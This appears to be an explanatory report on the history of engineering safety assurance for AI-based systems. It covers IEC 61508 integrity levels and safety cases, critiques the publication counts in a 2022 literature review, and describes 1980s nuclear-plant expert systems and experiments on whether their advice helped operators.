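# Safety research on artificial intelligence since the mid-1980s and the turn to assurance after 2016

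## What do "safety" and "assurance" mean in this history?

Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers practise it on railway signals, aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices. Artificial intelligence (AI) entered the field in the mid-to-late 1980s, with programs that looked for faults in nuclear power plants and reported them to operators. Researchers have since built AI that steers vehicles and recommends drug doses. *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature on AI and safety back to 1986. It finds that work on how to show such systems are safe stayed rare for decades, then grew quickly from 2016. This history is about why the growth came then and how much of it better computing hardware explains. Both answers depend on what counts as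 "safety" and as "assurance".

### From hazard to safety case

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, takes this definition of risk from IEC 61511, an international safety standard. The same hazard can carry very different risks. For example, a motorised hospital bed that runs too fast poses a small risk in an empty hall but a large one at the top of a ramp.

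IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for automatic protection systems. The commission's introductory slides on the standard (IEC, 2022) give the example of equipment that carries a patient. When the speed passes a set limit, a valve closes and brings the equipment to a safe stop. That automatic response is a safety function. Hazard analysis determines what the function has to do, and risk assessment determines how well it has to do it. A safety requirement for the valve must therefore specify both the action and the tolerable rate of failure.

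IEC 61508 limits the rate of failure through four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 1 allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level divides the limit by ten. Level 4 thus allows fewer than 10⁻⁸, the figure that Silva Neto and colleagues cite for highly safety-critical systems. That is less than one failure in about 11,000 years.

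Testing alone cannot establish a failure rate that low. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below 10⁻⁸, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 0.05 at λ = 10⁻⁸. That takes T ≈ 3/λ, or 300 million hours, which is roughly 34,000 years for one machine or 34 years for a thousand machines running continuously. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match real use and that nobody changes the software in the meantime. Engineers therefore also use other evidence, such as analyses of how each component can fail, design reviews, mathematical proofs where possible, and records of earlier use.

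A safety case brings this evidence together. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe it as a document in which the developers give a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate as intended in a defined environment. The argument covers only that use and environment, so a safety case for a patient carrier on level floors does not support using it on a slope.

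Engineers also speak of an assurance case, which has the same structure but may concern properties other than safety. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a technical report for the US Navy, divide it into a claim about the system, smaller claims that support it, and a technical argument, based on evidence, for each smaller claim. The intended reader is a sceptical expert, such as an engineer at an aviation authority. Pilots need not follow the argument because they rely on the process by which the authority accepts or rejects it. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, asks that the argument be indefeasible, a philosophical term for a justification that no further information would overturn, which is a demanding standard for any system that operates outside controlled conditions.

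Much of the evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, the statement of what it should do. Validation checks whether the specification captures what the people concerned need. If the specification says that a valve closes at 3 metres per second, a verifier checks that it does so every time. Validation is still needed to check whether that is slow enough for a patient with a broken neck, because a system can meet its specification and still be dangerous.

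Kroll and Berzins use the terms this way, but not everyone does. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) adopts a definition in which validation determines whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which Kroll and Berzins would call verification. So a claim that researchers have "validated" an AI system can mean two different things, depending on who makes it.

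Safety also differs from reliability. A patient carrier that does not move is safe but does not do its job. Habli and colleagues complain that technologists often reduce the safety of AI to robustness, or how well a system maintains its performance, without tracing whether a given technical flaw would harm a patient. A drop in accuracy is a safety problem when the errors can lead to harm, which depends on the setting.

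### Narrow and wide senses of assurance

Definitions of assurance vary a little even within safety engineering. In *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2019) define it as "justified confidence or certainty in a system's capabilities, including its safety". On this definition, assurance is a state that someone reaches, and safety is one capability among several. A year later, Habli and colleagues write that safety assurance "is concerned with demonstrating confidence in a system's safety", which emphasizes the demonstration instead. Silva Neto and colleagues start from these two definitions and add time, defining safety assurance as the activities, means and methods, throughout a system's lifecycle, that produce arguments that the system has met its safety requirements.

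The idea of covering the whole lifecycle comes from older standards, including IEC 61508, but it is especially important for AI. Habli and colleagues point out that introducing an AI system in a hospital typically changes how the hospital works, which undermines the assumptions in a safety case finished before delivery. McDermid and colleagues propose using machine learning to supply new evidence so that engineers can update the safety case as the system's behaviour changes. In the rest of this report, safety assurance means the activities throughout a system's life that produce justified confidence that the system meets its safety requirements.

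Batarseh and colleagues define "AI assurance" much more broadly, as a process applied at every stage of engineering that ensures the outcomes of an intelligent system are valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy, explainable to a layman, ethical in context, unbiased and fair to users. The definition does not include the word "safe". Their examples of AI include forecasting revenue and classifying customers, where an error may be costly or unjust without physically endangering anyone. An emergency stop that no layman could understand might satisfy a safety engineer yet fall short of this definition.

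The two senses overlap. Habli and colleagues note that if a diagnostic system's training data represent some communities poorly, the bias could make diagnosis unsafe for patients from those communities. Safety assurance covers this kind of unfairness because it may harm someone, but it doesn't cover an unfair revenue forecast.

Batarseh and colleagues also write that the term "assurance" has rarely been applied to conventional software engineering and belongs instead to AI and learning algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with practice in aviation, where a hardware standard from 2000, DO-254, has "design assurance" in its title, and developers of flight software have long had to make a case for airworthiness. The vocabulary was in use well before the recent growth in AI research, but researchers had to work out how to apply it to a new kind of program.

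"AI safety" is also the name of a separate research tradition concerned with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. In this report, "safety" without a qualifier means safety in the engineering sense.

### How an expert system and a neural network reach an answer

An expert system, also known as a knowledge-based system, draws conclusions by applying if-then rules that people have written by hand. Kroll and Berzins mention one that diagnoses faults in a vehicle engine from maintenance manuals and fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to its possible causes. A toy version could contain these two lines:

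> Facts: oil pressure is low; engine temperature is high.
> Rule: if oil pressure is low and engine temperature is high, then suspect the oil pump.

The program's inference engine compares the facts with the conditions of each rule. Here both conditions hold, so it adds "suspect the oil pump" to the facts and searches again. If there is another rule that the operator should stop the engine whenever the pump is suspect, that rule now applies too. The program repeats this until no rule yields anything new. Anyone who doubts the result can read back through the chain of rules behind it.

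A neural network contains no such rules. It is a large collection of simple arithmetical units, and its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure fits to examples. Take two engines, with readings on a scale from 0 to 1:

> Engine A: pressure 0.2, temperature 0.9, pump faulty (target 1).
> Engine B: pressure 0.8, temperature 0.4, pump sound (target 0).

The smallest possible network has one unit, which multiplies each reading by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1 that can be treated as the estimated probability of a fault. With both weights and the constant at zero, the estimate is 0.50 for every engine. Training compares the estimate with the target and shifts each weight by the error multiplied by the corresponding reading, and the constant by the error itself. After one step on Engine A, the weights for pressure and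 temperature are 0.10 and 0.45, and the estimate for that engine has risen to 0.72. A step on Engine B then lowers the weight for pressure to about −0.45, so high pressure now counts as evidence against a fault. This rule came from the arithmetic and the two examples, not from an engineer. Practical networks have many layers and a vast number of weights, and training goes through the examples many times.

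Neither program has a complete specification in the usual sense, though the reasons differ. People have written every rule in an expert system, and an inspector can read them, but nobody has stated what the whole system should do in each situation. Kroll and Berzins describe the specification as implicit in the facts and rules, with behaviour emerging as the inference engine combines them. Forty yes-or-no facts allow about a trillion combinations, and two rules that each look sensible may together produce an absurd result.

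Developers specify a learned component's behaviour through the examples they choose and the objective they set for training, so anything missing from the examples is also missing from the specification. Habli and colleagues show how this could happen with the AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The system uses 48 features of the electronic patient record, which cannot include the fluid a patient loses unnoticed, for example through the skin. It might therefore recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much, and more training on the same records would not fix this.

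Repairing a rule-based program also differs from repairing a neural network. A programmer who finds a bad rule can rewrite it, although its effects on other conclusions need checking. In the toy network, the step that improved the answer for Engine B lowered the estimate for Engine A from 0.72 back to 0.47, because both engines share the same weights. Kroll and Berzins argue that developers cannot fix many machine-learning systems case by case and have to judge them by overall error rates. Those rates can mislead. If helicopter parts are rare in the test data, a system that identifies aircraft parts may score well overall while getting every helicopter part wrong.

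Kroll and Berzins find that explicit rules make verification more straightforward, because they give a definite standard to check against, but can make validation harder, because they look self-evident and hide the assumptions of the people who chose them. A learned component is harder to verify because it lacks an explicit specification, but validation can naturally start by asking where the data came from, what the sensors measured and whom the sample missed. Kroll and Berzins conclude that there is not yet a complete account of how to assure either kind of system.

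### Three relations between AI and safety

Research that mentions both AI and safety can involve quite different activities, and Silva Neto and colleagues sort it by activity. Suppose a manufacturer wants to make the engine safer. One team trains a program on old accident reports and uses it to suggest hazards that the safety analysts might have overlooked. Here AI is a tool for the analysts. It runs offline, and its mistakes do harm only if they pass through the analysts' work into the design.

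Another team puts a neural network into the engine's controller to cut the fuel when it detects a dangerous fault. Here AI performs a safety function, and a missed fault may injure someone within seconds. The team might publish a paper reporting that the network detects 97% of faults in a test set. Silva Neto and colleagues have a category for work on such functions that gives no evidence of a safety assessment. This paper would belong there, because a detection rate alone is not enough to work out how often the engine will fail dangerously in service.

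Showing that the fuel cut-off meets its safety requirement is a further task. Papers on that task form the review's category C3 and are called "assurance papers" in the following chapters. They may propose a method of testing, a conventional device that overrides the network, or a way to structure the safety case. The distinction matters because research on the first two relations can grow for years without research on the third, and a combined count would miss the delay.

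The categories overlap, as the review itself acknowledges. McDermid and colleagues, for instance, use machine learning to build the safety case for an autonomous system, so their paper concerns both the analysts' tools and the assurance of the result. Programs that only advise a human operator are harder to classify, because the operator could be said to perform the safety function. Kroll and Berzins observe that hospital tools for predicting sepsis have needed no separate approval on roughly this reasoning, since a professional makes the final judgement, even though the tool changes that judgement. People may follow a machine's confident but wrong advice, or ignore correct advice. Habli and colleagues argue that once a clinician acts on the advice, nobody can assure the program in isolation, because the system now includes the clinician.

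## When did the research grow, and how far can the counts be trusted?

The fullest timeline of this research comes from Silva Neto and colleagues, who searched for peer-reviewed publications that connect AI with safety and sorted the results by hand. Their counts depend on both what researchers did and what the search could find.

### How the review gathered its papers

Silva Neto and colleagues ran their search on 26 August 2022 in five databases: ACM, Engineering Village, Scopus, Web of Science and Wiley. They set no starting date, and they searched titles, abstracts and keywords. To appear in the results, a paper had to meet four conditions:

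- It contained a term for a safety activity or its product, such as "hazard analysis", "risk assessment", "safety verification" or "safety case".
- It contained "method", "methodology", "technique", "approach" or "framework".
- It contained a term from AI, such as "machine learning", "neural network" or one of the names for expert systems.
- It contained no word from a list meant to screen out unrelated fields, such as "drug", "flood", "insurance" or "stock".

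They also left out preprints, the papers that researchers post online before peer review, because they had doubts about quality.

The search returned 5,090 unique papers. The reviewers excluded 4,112 of them, about four in five, as irrelevant based on title, abstract and keywords. Of the remaining 978, 414 used AI as an analyst's tool, 487 put AI into a safety function without giving evidence of a safety assessment, and 329 were assurance papers. Another 32 dealt with AI in modern industry generally, and 29 with AI in security functions that could affect safety. These figures add up to 1,291, more than 978, because many papers belong to more than one group.

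When the reviewers couldn't tell from an abstract whether a paper was about assurance, they counted it as an assurance paper so that they would read it in full. They kept such papers in the total even when the full text had little to do with assurance, so 329 is a generous count of the assurance papers the search found.

### The timeline

The oldest relevant paper dates from 1986 and the oldest assurance paper from 1994. The search found no assurance papers from the next eight years, and no more than four from any year up to 2015. Silva Neto and colleagues count 84 for 2021 and project 72 for all of 2022, which implies they had found about 47 by the day of the search. Subtracting these figures from the total of 329 gives a lower bound for 2016 to 2020.

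| Period | Assurance papers |
|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 0 |
| 1994 | 1 to 4 |
| 1995–2002 | 0 |
| 2003–2015 | at most 4 a year, so at most 52 |
| 2016–2020 | at least 142 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 1 January to 26 August 2022 | about 47 |

At least 273 of the 329 papers, or 83%, therefore appeared from 2016 onwards. Even with small errors in the yearly figures, most of the papers would still date from this period.

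Research on AI and safety as a whole started growing earlier. Silva Neto and colleagues find a first increase between 2008 and 2014, mostly in papers on analysts' tools and on safety functions that nobody had assessed. So for several years researchers increasingly applied AI to safety-related work, while hardly anyone published on how to show that the results were safe.

### Are the 329 papers really about assurance?

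Silva Neto and colleagues rated each assurance paper from 0 to 6 after reading it. They placed 144 papers in a high group (4 to 6), 70 in an average group (2 or 3) and 115 in a low group (0 or 1). They call this a quality rating, but it measures how much a paper contributes to the aims of their review, from "highly restrictive relevance" to "strong relevance", so a sound paper on a neighbouring topic could score 1.

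Many of the low ratings come from the generous sorting. The reviewers also put 161 of the 329 papers into at least one other group, and 73 of those were rated low, making up nearly two thirds of all low-rated papers. About 66 of the 329 papers, a fifth, do not explicitly mention AI, but only five of these were rated high. For a strict count of papers on the assurance of AI, 144 is a better figure than 329.

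The rise still seems to appear under this stricter standard. The average rating rose from 1.0 in 2015 to 3.43 in 2022, with dips in 2017 and 2021, and from 2019 the high group was the largest every year. If loosely related papers had produced most of the growth, the average should have fallen. Averages from before 2016 are much less informative, because one or two highly rated papers could raise the average for a whole year, as happened in 2012.

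The ratings still warrant some caution. The first author led the work and discussed the results with other researchers, which is a weaker check than having two people rate the papers separately and measuring how often they agree. The reviewers were also looking for methods that would help with today's systems, so recent papers had an advantage.

Other reviews show how much the totals depend on the rules for keeping a paper. *A Systematic Literature Review About the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Nascimento and colleagues, 2020) started with 4,870 papers and kept 59. *Artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems* (Wang and Chung, 2022) assessed 3,087 and kept 92, according to Silva Neto and colleagues, who attribute the smaller numbers partly to narrower search terms. The looser rule for keeping papers must also explain some of the difference, since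 the 144 high-rated papers are 2.8% of 5,090, close to the 3.0% that Wang and Chung kept.

Wang and Chung present their paper as the first review of AI in safety-critical systems, and they hope to reduce "literature fragmentation" by promoting the term "safety-critical". Nascimento and colleagues had covered safety in autonomous vehicles two years earlier, so the claim to be first is itself an example of that fragmentation. Silva Neto and colleagues discuss fifteen reviews that relate safety to AI in some way, and all but one date from 2020 or later. This is modest extra evidence of growth, because people usually write reviews once there is enough research to review.

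### What the search leaves out

A hypothetical 1990 paper on checking an expert system for contradictory rules, a method it calls "verification of knowledge bases", would fail the first search condition because the list contains "safety verification" but not "verification" alone. It would fail even if the expert system advised operators in a nuclear plant, unless the abstract also used one of the listed safety phrases.

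The search would also miss much machine learning research because it uses different terms. A researcher might prove that small changes to an image cannot make a neural network misread a road sign, and call the result "robustness". The search would miss that paper, even though the proof is useful evidence for a safety case. The rule against preprints removes more of this research, since people in machine learning often post their work online first. A later peer-reviewed version would count if it used the search terms.

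The list of forbidden words may also have removed relevant papers. "Drug" would exclude a paper on the assurance of a program that recommends drug doses, "stock" would exclude a railway paper that mentions rolling stock, and "asset" would exclude a paper that calls a turbine an asset, as maintenance engineers do. Silva Neto and colleagues built the list by looking at early results and removing fields that seemed unrelated, so it probably cut far more irrelevant papers than relevant ones. But it is hard to estimate how many relevant papers from medicine, railways and power generation it removed.

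### A survey without the safety filter

A survey by Batarseh and colleagues gives some idea of what the search missed. It covers 1985 to 2021. They searched for "assurance", "validation", "verification" and "testing" together with the names of AI's branches, so a paper did not have to mention safety. They also included dissertations and industry white papers, and identified more than 200 works that offer a method.

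Several of the works they cite date from between 1995 and 2002, a period from which the other review has no assurance papers. Jones and colleagues wrote in 1997 on genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by varying and selecting candidates. That same year, Hailu and Sommer wrote on reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, and in 1999 Paladini wrote on neural networks. Tsai and colleagues (1999) and Onoyama and Tsuruta (2000) looked for assurance methods that would work across many systems.

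These works need not be about safety, so they do not show that Silva Neto and colleagues misapplied their own criteria. But they show that during the eight empty years researchers were still asking whether AI programs worked as intended, though not in the vocabulary of safety engineering, or at least not in papers that the search could find.

Batarseh and colleagues find that assurance research dealt mainly with knowledge-based systems until the early 1990s. Work on programs that learn from data was sparse in the 1990s, picked up in the 2000s and rose sharply in the 2010s, when explaining the output of learned models became a major topic. Their survey therefore shows an existing field moving from hand-written rules to learned behaviour, whereas the first few assurance papers in the other survey look like the beginning of a field. Their account seems more accurate for the checking of AI programs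 in general, but it may still be right to speak of a new field for the narrower task of showing that an AI-based safety function meets its safety requirement.

Both surveys report a recent rise, but the statistics in the second are weak. Batarseh and colleagues call the growth "undeniable" and fit trend lines to the number of works in eleven categories, such as deep learning and computer vision. A p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real trend, and researchers commonly require a value below 0.05. The p-values for these lines range from 0.15 for reinforcement learning to 0.97 for knowledge-based systems, so none of the trends is statistically significant.

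The research may still have grown. Two hundred works across eleven categories and 37 years is about one work per category every two years, too few to detect anything but a very strong trend. A single straight line also poorly describes a long flat period followed by a sudden rise. But Batarseh and colleagues extend the lines into the future to predict further growth, which the p-values don't support.

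Their scores also cannot show whether the research improved. They give each work up to ten points, and all sixteen works with nine or ten points date from 2016 or later. However, two of the points are for declaring success, and another is for supplying a large dataset. An expert system built from written rules would have had no reason to use such a dataset, so an older work could score lower because of the kind of system it examined, however good the work was.

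### Two waves or three, and what happened in 2021

Silva Neto and colleagues describe two waves of growth when they discuss the counts, from 2008 to 2014 and from 2016 onwards, but three waves in their historical account. The first consists of expert systems that advised human operators in the 1980s and 1990s. The second began in the early 2000s, as machine learning displaced expert systems and researchers more often put AI inside the control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that steers a machine. The third began in 2009 and strengthened from 2016.

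The years from 2009 to 2014 thus belong to the first wave in one account and to the third in the other. This is probably because one account is based on the number of papers and the other on their content, and because the early work on expert systems was too small to show up as a wave in the numbers. The choice affects the search for causes. Dating the latest wave from 2009 requires a cause that was already present then, whereas the steep rise in assurance papers started about seven years later.

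Their remarks on 2021 are harder to reconcile. They first write that all groups grew from 2016 except analysts' tools, which dipped in 2018 and 2021. They then report a drop in 2021 in every group except analysts' tools, but later write that assurance papers increased more steeply that year than the other two large groups. The first and third remarks are consistent, so the second is probably a mistake. If so, only analysts' tools declined in 2021, and assurance papers were still increasing.

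The apparent fall in 2022 comes from a projection. Silva Neto and colleagues had data for 238 days of the year and multiplied their counts by 365/238, or about 1.53. They report that assurance papers fell by 10%, from 84 to 72, but that is a 14% decrease. The multiplication assumes that papers reach the databases at an even rate all year. Many of the assurance papers they cite come from SAFECOMP, a yearly conference on computer safety that normally meets in September, so its 2022 papers would mostly have come too late for the search. Databases also take time to add new papers. The true figure for 2022 was probably higher than 72, and there is no good reason to infer a decline.

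*Artificial intelligence for safety-critical systems* (2023), a later survey, describes substantial research and engineering on self-driving vehicles and drones, as well as new and revised safety standards. This fits continued activity better than a loss of interest. The yearly counts end in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot show how much the arrival of widely used general-purpose models changed the volume of assurance research.

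### Did safety's share of AI research rise?

AI research of every kind was growing during these years, and assurance papers might simply have grown with it. According to figures that Batarseh and colleagues cite, AI accounted for 3% of the world's peer-reviewed papers in 2018, triple its share twenty years earlier. On arXiv, the field's main preprint archive, the number of AI papers increased more than twentyfold between 2010 and 2019, or about 40% a year. This probably overstates the growth of the research itself, because more researchers began posting preprints.

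Assurance papers went from at most four in 2015 to 84 in 2021, at least a 21-fold increase, or about 66% a year. Assurance seems to have grown faster than AI research as a whole, although the periods compared do not match exactly and only one of the counts includes preprints. It was still a very small part of AI research. If the world publishes two to three million peer-reviewed papers a year and 3% are about AI, that is 60,000 to 90,000 AI papers, and 84 is roughly one in a thousand of them.

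A growth rate that starts from four papers can change a lot if the search missed even a few. If it missed ten assurance papers in 2015 and none in 2021, the increase was only sixfold, or about 35% a year, which is slower than the growth on arXiv. Missing the same proportion in both years would not change the rate, but the search may have become better at finding relevant papers over time. A researcher who tested neural networks in 2012 had less reason to write "safety assurance" in an abstract than one who did the same in 2021, when there was a literature under that name, so some of the measured rise could reflect a change in how papers were labelled.

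Comparing assurance papers with the other groups in the same review avoids part of this difficulty, because the papers in every group came from the same search of the same databases. The assurance group made up about 22% of the group memberships that Silva Neto and colleagues recorded for papers published before 2021, and about 33% for papers published in 2021. General growth in AI publishing cannot explain that shift, since it should have raised the other groups too. A change of label could still explain some of it, if authors who would once have reported only a detection rate began to add a safety argument and say so in the abstract, although actually adding the argument also changes the research.

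## What were the expert systems of the 1980s meant to do for safety?

Much of the early research on AI and safety concerned nuclear power. The accident in March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, gave researchers a motive. Experts told Pollack (1982), a reporter for the New York Times, that the control room displays had held all the information needed to determine the state of the plant. But the operators could not sort it in time. A control room of that period had thousands of dials, meters, gauges and lights, and a malfunction could set off hundreds of lights and alarms at once. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse.

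### From displays to expert systems

Engineers first tried to improve the displays. In July 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a rule requiring plants to show the most important safety information in one place, generally on a computer screen. The rule required only a display, but some developers were already going further. A European system called Halo, for example, suppressed all but the most important alarm.

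*Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Safety* (1990), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report on a 1988 meeting, later described a similar progression. Plants had added so many displays and warning lights that operators were overburdened. Designers responded by ranking the information, then by adding diagnosis, trend analysis and checks on recovery actions. Expert systems were the next step, because they could apply a large body of specialist knowledge to the same data.

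One of the first such systems came from EG&G Idaho, a contractor at a US government laboratory. Nelson (1982), in *REACTOR*, compares a reactor crew to a doctor, who has little to do for a healthy patient but must diagnose and treat an emergency quickly. His program chained if-then rules about how parts of the plant affect one another and could, in Pollack's hypothetical example, trace falling pressure in a tank to a broken pipe. When it could not reach a conclusion, it identified the missing information and prompted the operator for it.

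Nelson presented this work four years before the oldest relevant paper that Silva Neto and colleagues found. Their counts therefore miss the beginning of the research, and AI reached nuclear safety a few years before the usual date of the mid-to-late 1980s.

### Three systems step by step

By the end of the decade, developers had programs for several of the tasks that had overwhelmed operators. *Use of Expert Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Uhrig, 1989) describes more than a dozen of these programs. Robert Uhrig worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee, and the NRC helped pay for his review.

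REALM, the Reactor Emergency Alarm Level Monitor, helped staff decide how serious an emergency was. American plants used four levels: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Each level required the utility to take specific actions, so a wrong classification could lead to the wrong response. The NRC's guidance on choosing a level was about 20 pages long, and staff sometimes had to choose before they knew what was happening, when readings were missing or contradicted each other.

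The program first compared the observed symptoms with a stored list of events that can occur in a nuclear plant to identify a likely cause. It then recommended an emergency level and gave its reasons. Uhrig's paper from the previous year, *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Enhance the Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, describes a further step called vulnerability analysis, in which the program listed the events that would raise the emergency level and what the staff would have to do to lower it.

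The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which US utilities fund, sponsored the development of REALM for the Indian Point 2 plant in New York. Staff there ran it alongside their normal procedures in two emergency drills. Uhrig writes that it performed well but gives no figures, such as how often its classification matched the one staff reached without it.

A second EPRI project dealt with the next problem, finding the right instructions. At the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan, engineers were testing a program that contained the plant's emergency operating procedures as about 250 rules. It ran on the same computer as the safety display and took its readings directly from the plant, so operators did not have to type anything during an emergency. Whenever a reading changed, the program looked for rules whose conditions matched the plant's new state. It could evaluate all the rules in less than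 a second and recommended steps within seconds. Operators could also ask for an explanation.

A paper procedure can contain the same instructions, but the reader has to find the relevant page and keep checking whether it still applies. The program took over that searching and checking. But it could not correct the procedures, so if the instructions were wrong for a particular accident, the program's rules would be wrong too.

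The third program, Diagnosis of Multiple Alarms, had been in use for several years at the Savannah River reactors in South Carolina, which made material for nuclear weapons. It received signals from 235 alarms. If each alarm is either on or off, there are 2²³⁵ possible patterns, or more than 5 × 10⁷⁰, too many to write a diagnosis for each. The developers drew a logic tree for each malfunction they had considered, showing which alarms it would set off. A simple diagnosis usually needed only one tree, and the program combined several trees to give more detail.

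Once the program had a diagnosis, it displayed it with the procedure to follow. If a more urgent diagnosis came up, it automatically replaced the first on the screen. Operators saw one probable cause and one course of action instead of a wall of flashing lights. This was close to what the crew at Three Mile Island had lacked, but the program could provide it only for accidents for which somebody had drawn a tree.

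Sources differ on whether this program was an expert system. In 1982 Pollack described it as already working but wrote that expert systems were still in the future, whereas Uhrig included it among the expert systems of 1989. The term had apparently widened in the meantime, which affects any count of such systems.

### How many there were and where people used them

Uhrig reports a census by Bernard and Washio that identified 287 expert systems, with 145 in the United States, 71 in Japan, 29 in France and 42 in all other countries. The census sorted the systems by purpose, and its percentages give the approximate numbers below.

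| Purpose | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 20.5% | 59 |
| Real-time diagnosis | 15.0% | 43 |
| Maintenance | 12.2% | 35 |
| Plant management | 10.1% | 29 |
| Control | 8.7% | 25 |
| Engineering tools | 7.3% | 21 |
| Plant design | 7.3% | 21 |
| Other purposes | 18.9% | 54 |

The census is a better guide to what developers hoped for than to what plants used. Uhrig calls the entries "potential applications", and in 1988 he wrote that few expert systems were in use in nuclear plants. Decision support, real-time diagnosis and control make up 44% of the entries, and he notes that most of the systems were meant to assist operators. Yet most of those in operation, particularly in the United States, ran outside the control room or assisted people other than reactor operators. They planned refuelling and shutdowns, checked compliance with the plant's technical limits,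 looked for fuel leaks and gave advice on welding.

One of them, CLEO, shows why this kind of work was attractive. CLEO ("Clone of Leo") was named after an expert on refuelling a test reactor at Hanford in Washington State. Given the present and intended arrangement of the core, it listed the refuelling moves in less than 30 seconds, while conventional methods took days or weeks. The time saved was easy to measure, and engineers had time to check the list before anyone moved any fuel.

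All the systems Uhrig describes in detail were advisory, and only the emergency-procedure program dealt with safety-related systems. The IAEA's 1990 report does mention a small set of rule-based programs that controlled process plants directly, but it treats them as a separate case and says there is "no question" of expert systems fully replacing people or taking a superior role.

Uhrig suggests that utilities were cautious because they did not want to submit an uncertain technology to regulatory review until they were sure the benefits would justify the effort. The main question about any new system was whether its failure could require the existing safety systems to respond. The failure of a program that gave welding advice clearly would not, but the failure of one that recommended emergency actions might. Conventional methods of verification and validation also did not suit expert systems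 well.

Regulators had reason to worry about the content of the rules too. Uhrig notes that the finer points of an expert's judgement were difficult to capture, and that each program knew only a narrow field and lacked common sense. He adds that an expert system had limited ability to recognize when a situation lay outside its field. Researchers tried to make programs fail gradually and predictably in such cases, a property they called robustness.

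As a result, expert systems spread fastest in the uses least related to the problem that had prompted them. Uhrig recognized this and argued that developers had to pursue the harder control room applications, because otherwise the systems would not have the hoped-for effect on safety.

### Did the advice help operators?

The NRC paid EG&G Idaho to test an expert system for nuclear reactor operators. The company built a prototype based on response trees, which Nelson had introduced in 1982. A response tree sets out the alternative ways of doing a job, such as the routes water can take to the reactor core. If a pump has failed or lost power, the program can rule out every route that needs it and recommend one that still works. *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators*, a conference paper from October 1984, describes a prototype with colour displays and a transparent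 touch panel, connected to a computer simulation of a reactor.

In the first experiment, in 1983, 28 reactor operators had to align a piping system to inject coolant into a simulated reactor and stop its temperature from rising. The researchers compared performance with and without the response tree and found no improvement, as EG&G Idaho reported in *Response tree evaluation*. The company considered the lessons for designing and testing such aids more important than this result. It developed an enhanced version, the automated response tree system, and tested it in a second controlled experiment, again with trained operators. Its September 1985 report, also titled *Response tree evaluation*, compares the two experiments.

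The 1983 experiment found no improvement, but it could easily have missed a modest but worthwhile one. If 14 operators had the aid and 14 did not, then by the usual statistical standards the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit was at least about one standard deviation. With a benefit that large, the average operator with the aid would outperform about 84% of those without it. Still, the experiment did not support the assumption that sound advice on a screen would automatically make operators perform better.

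A later experiment was more encouraging. In spring 1991, researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway tested DISKET, a rule-based diagnostic system from the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, on a full simulator of a pressurized water reactor. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that DISKET improved the quality of operators' diagnoses. This is consistent with the first Idaho result because operators at Halden had to work out what had gone wrong, while those in Idaho had to get coolant flowing. An aid may well help with diagnosis but add little to the second task, especially if trained operators already know which valves to open.

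In aerospace, Atamer (2001) tested an expert system meant to help astronauts run experiments outside their own specialty. It had been used for a sleep experiment on two Space Shuttle flights. Thirty people stood in for the astronauts on the ground and dealt with instrument faults, on one day with the program and on another without it. Comparing each person's results under the two conditions removes much of the variation between people, so this design can detect smaller effects than a comparison of separate groups. The program did not improve the rate of correct detections, although it did improve another measure. In both fields, the benefit depended on which part of the task the researchers measured.

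### Trust, rejection and the division of work

Researchers and regulators worried from the start about how these systems would affect operators. Leo Beltracchi, a human-factors engineer at the NRC, told Pollack in 1982 that one had to worry about "who's in control, the operator or the computer". Uhrig warned more specifically in 1989 that a user might depend so heavily on the program's guidance that they ignored other indications that contradicted it. A system that only gave advice could therefore still cause an accident.

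The opposite problem was that operators might not use the program at all. Uhrig asked whether they would trust it when they needed it, and he wanted the displays to match the way operators already pictured the plant. Jerrold Kaplan, of the expert-system company Teknowledge, pointed out that human experts make mistakes, so a program that copies them perfectly will too, even if it contains no programming errors. He thought that people were not yet ready to accept this from a computer.

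It is hard to reduce one of these risks without increasing the other. Operators will trust a program that is nearly always right, but its record also gives them less reason to check it when it is wrong. Explanations were supposed to help by showing operators the evidence for a conclusion, so that they could reject the conclusion if they disagreed. But explanations take time to read, and operators needed the programs most when they had little time.

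The NRC was developing its own Reactor Safety Assessment System for its operations centre, where a team would assess a serious incident at a plant. To guard against over-reliance, the person operating the program would report its conclusions to the team as only one contribution to the discussion. This is a sensible safeguard for experts in an office, but a control room crew with minutes to act cannot hold the same kind of discussion.

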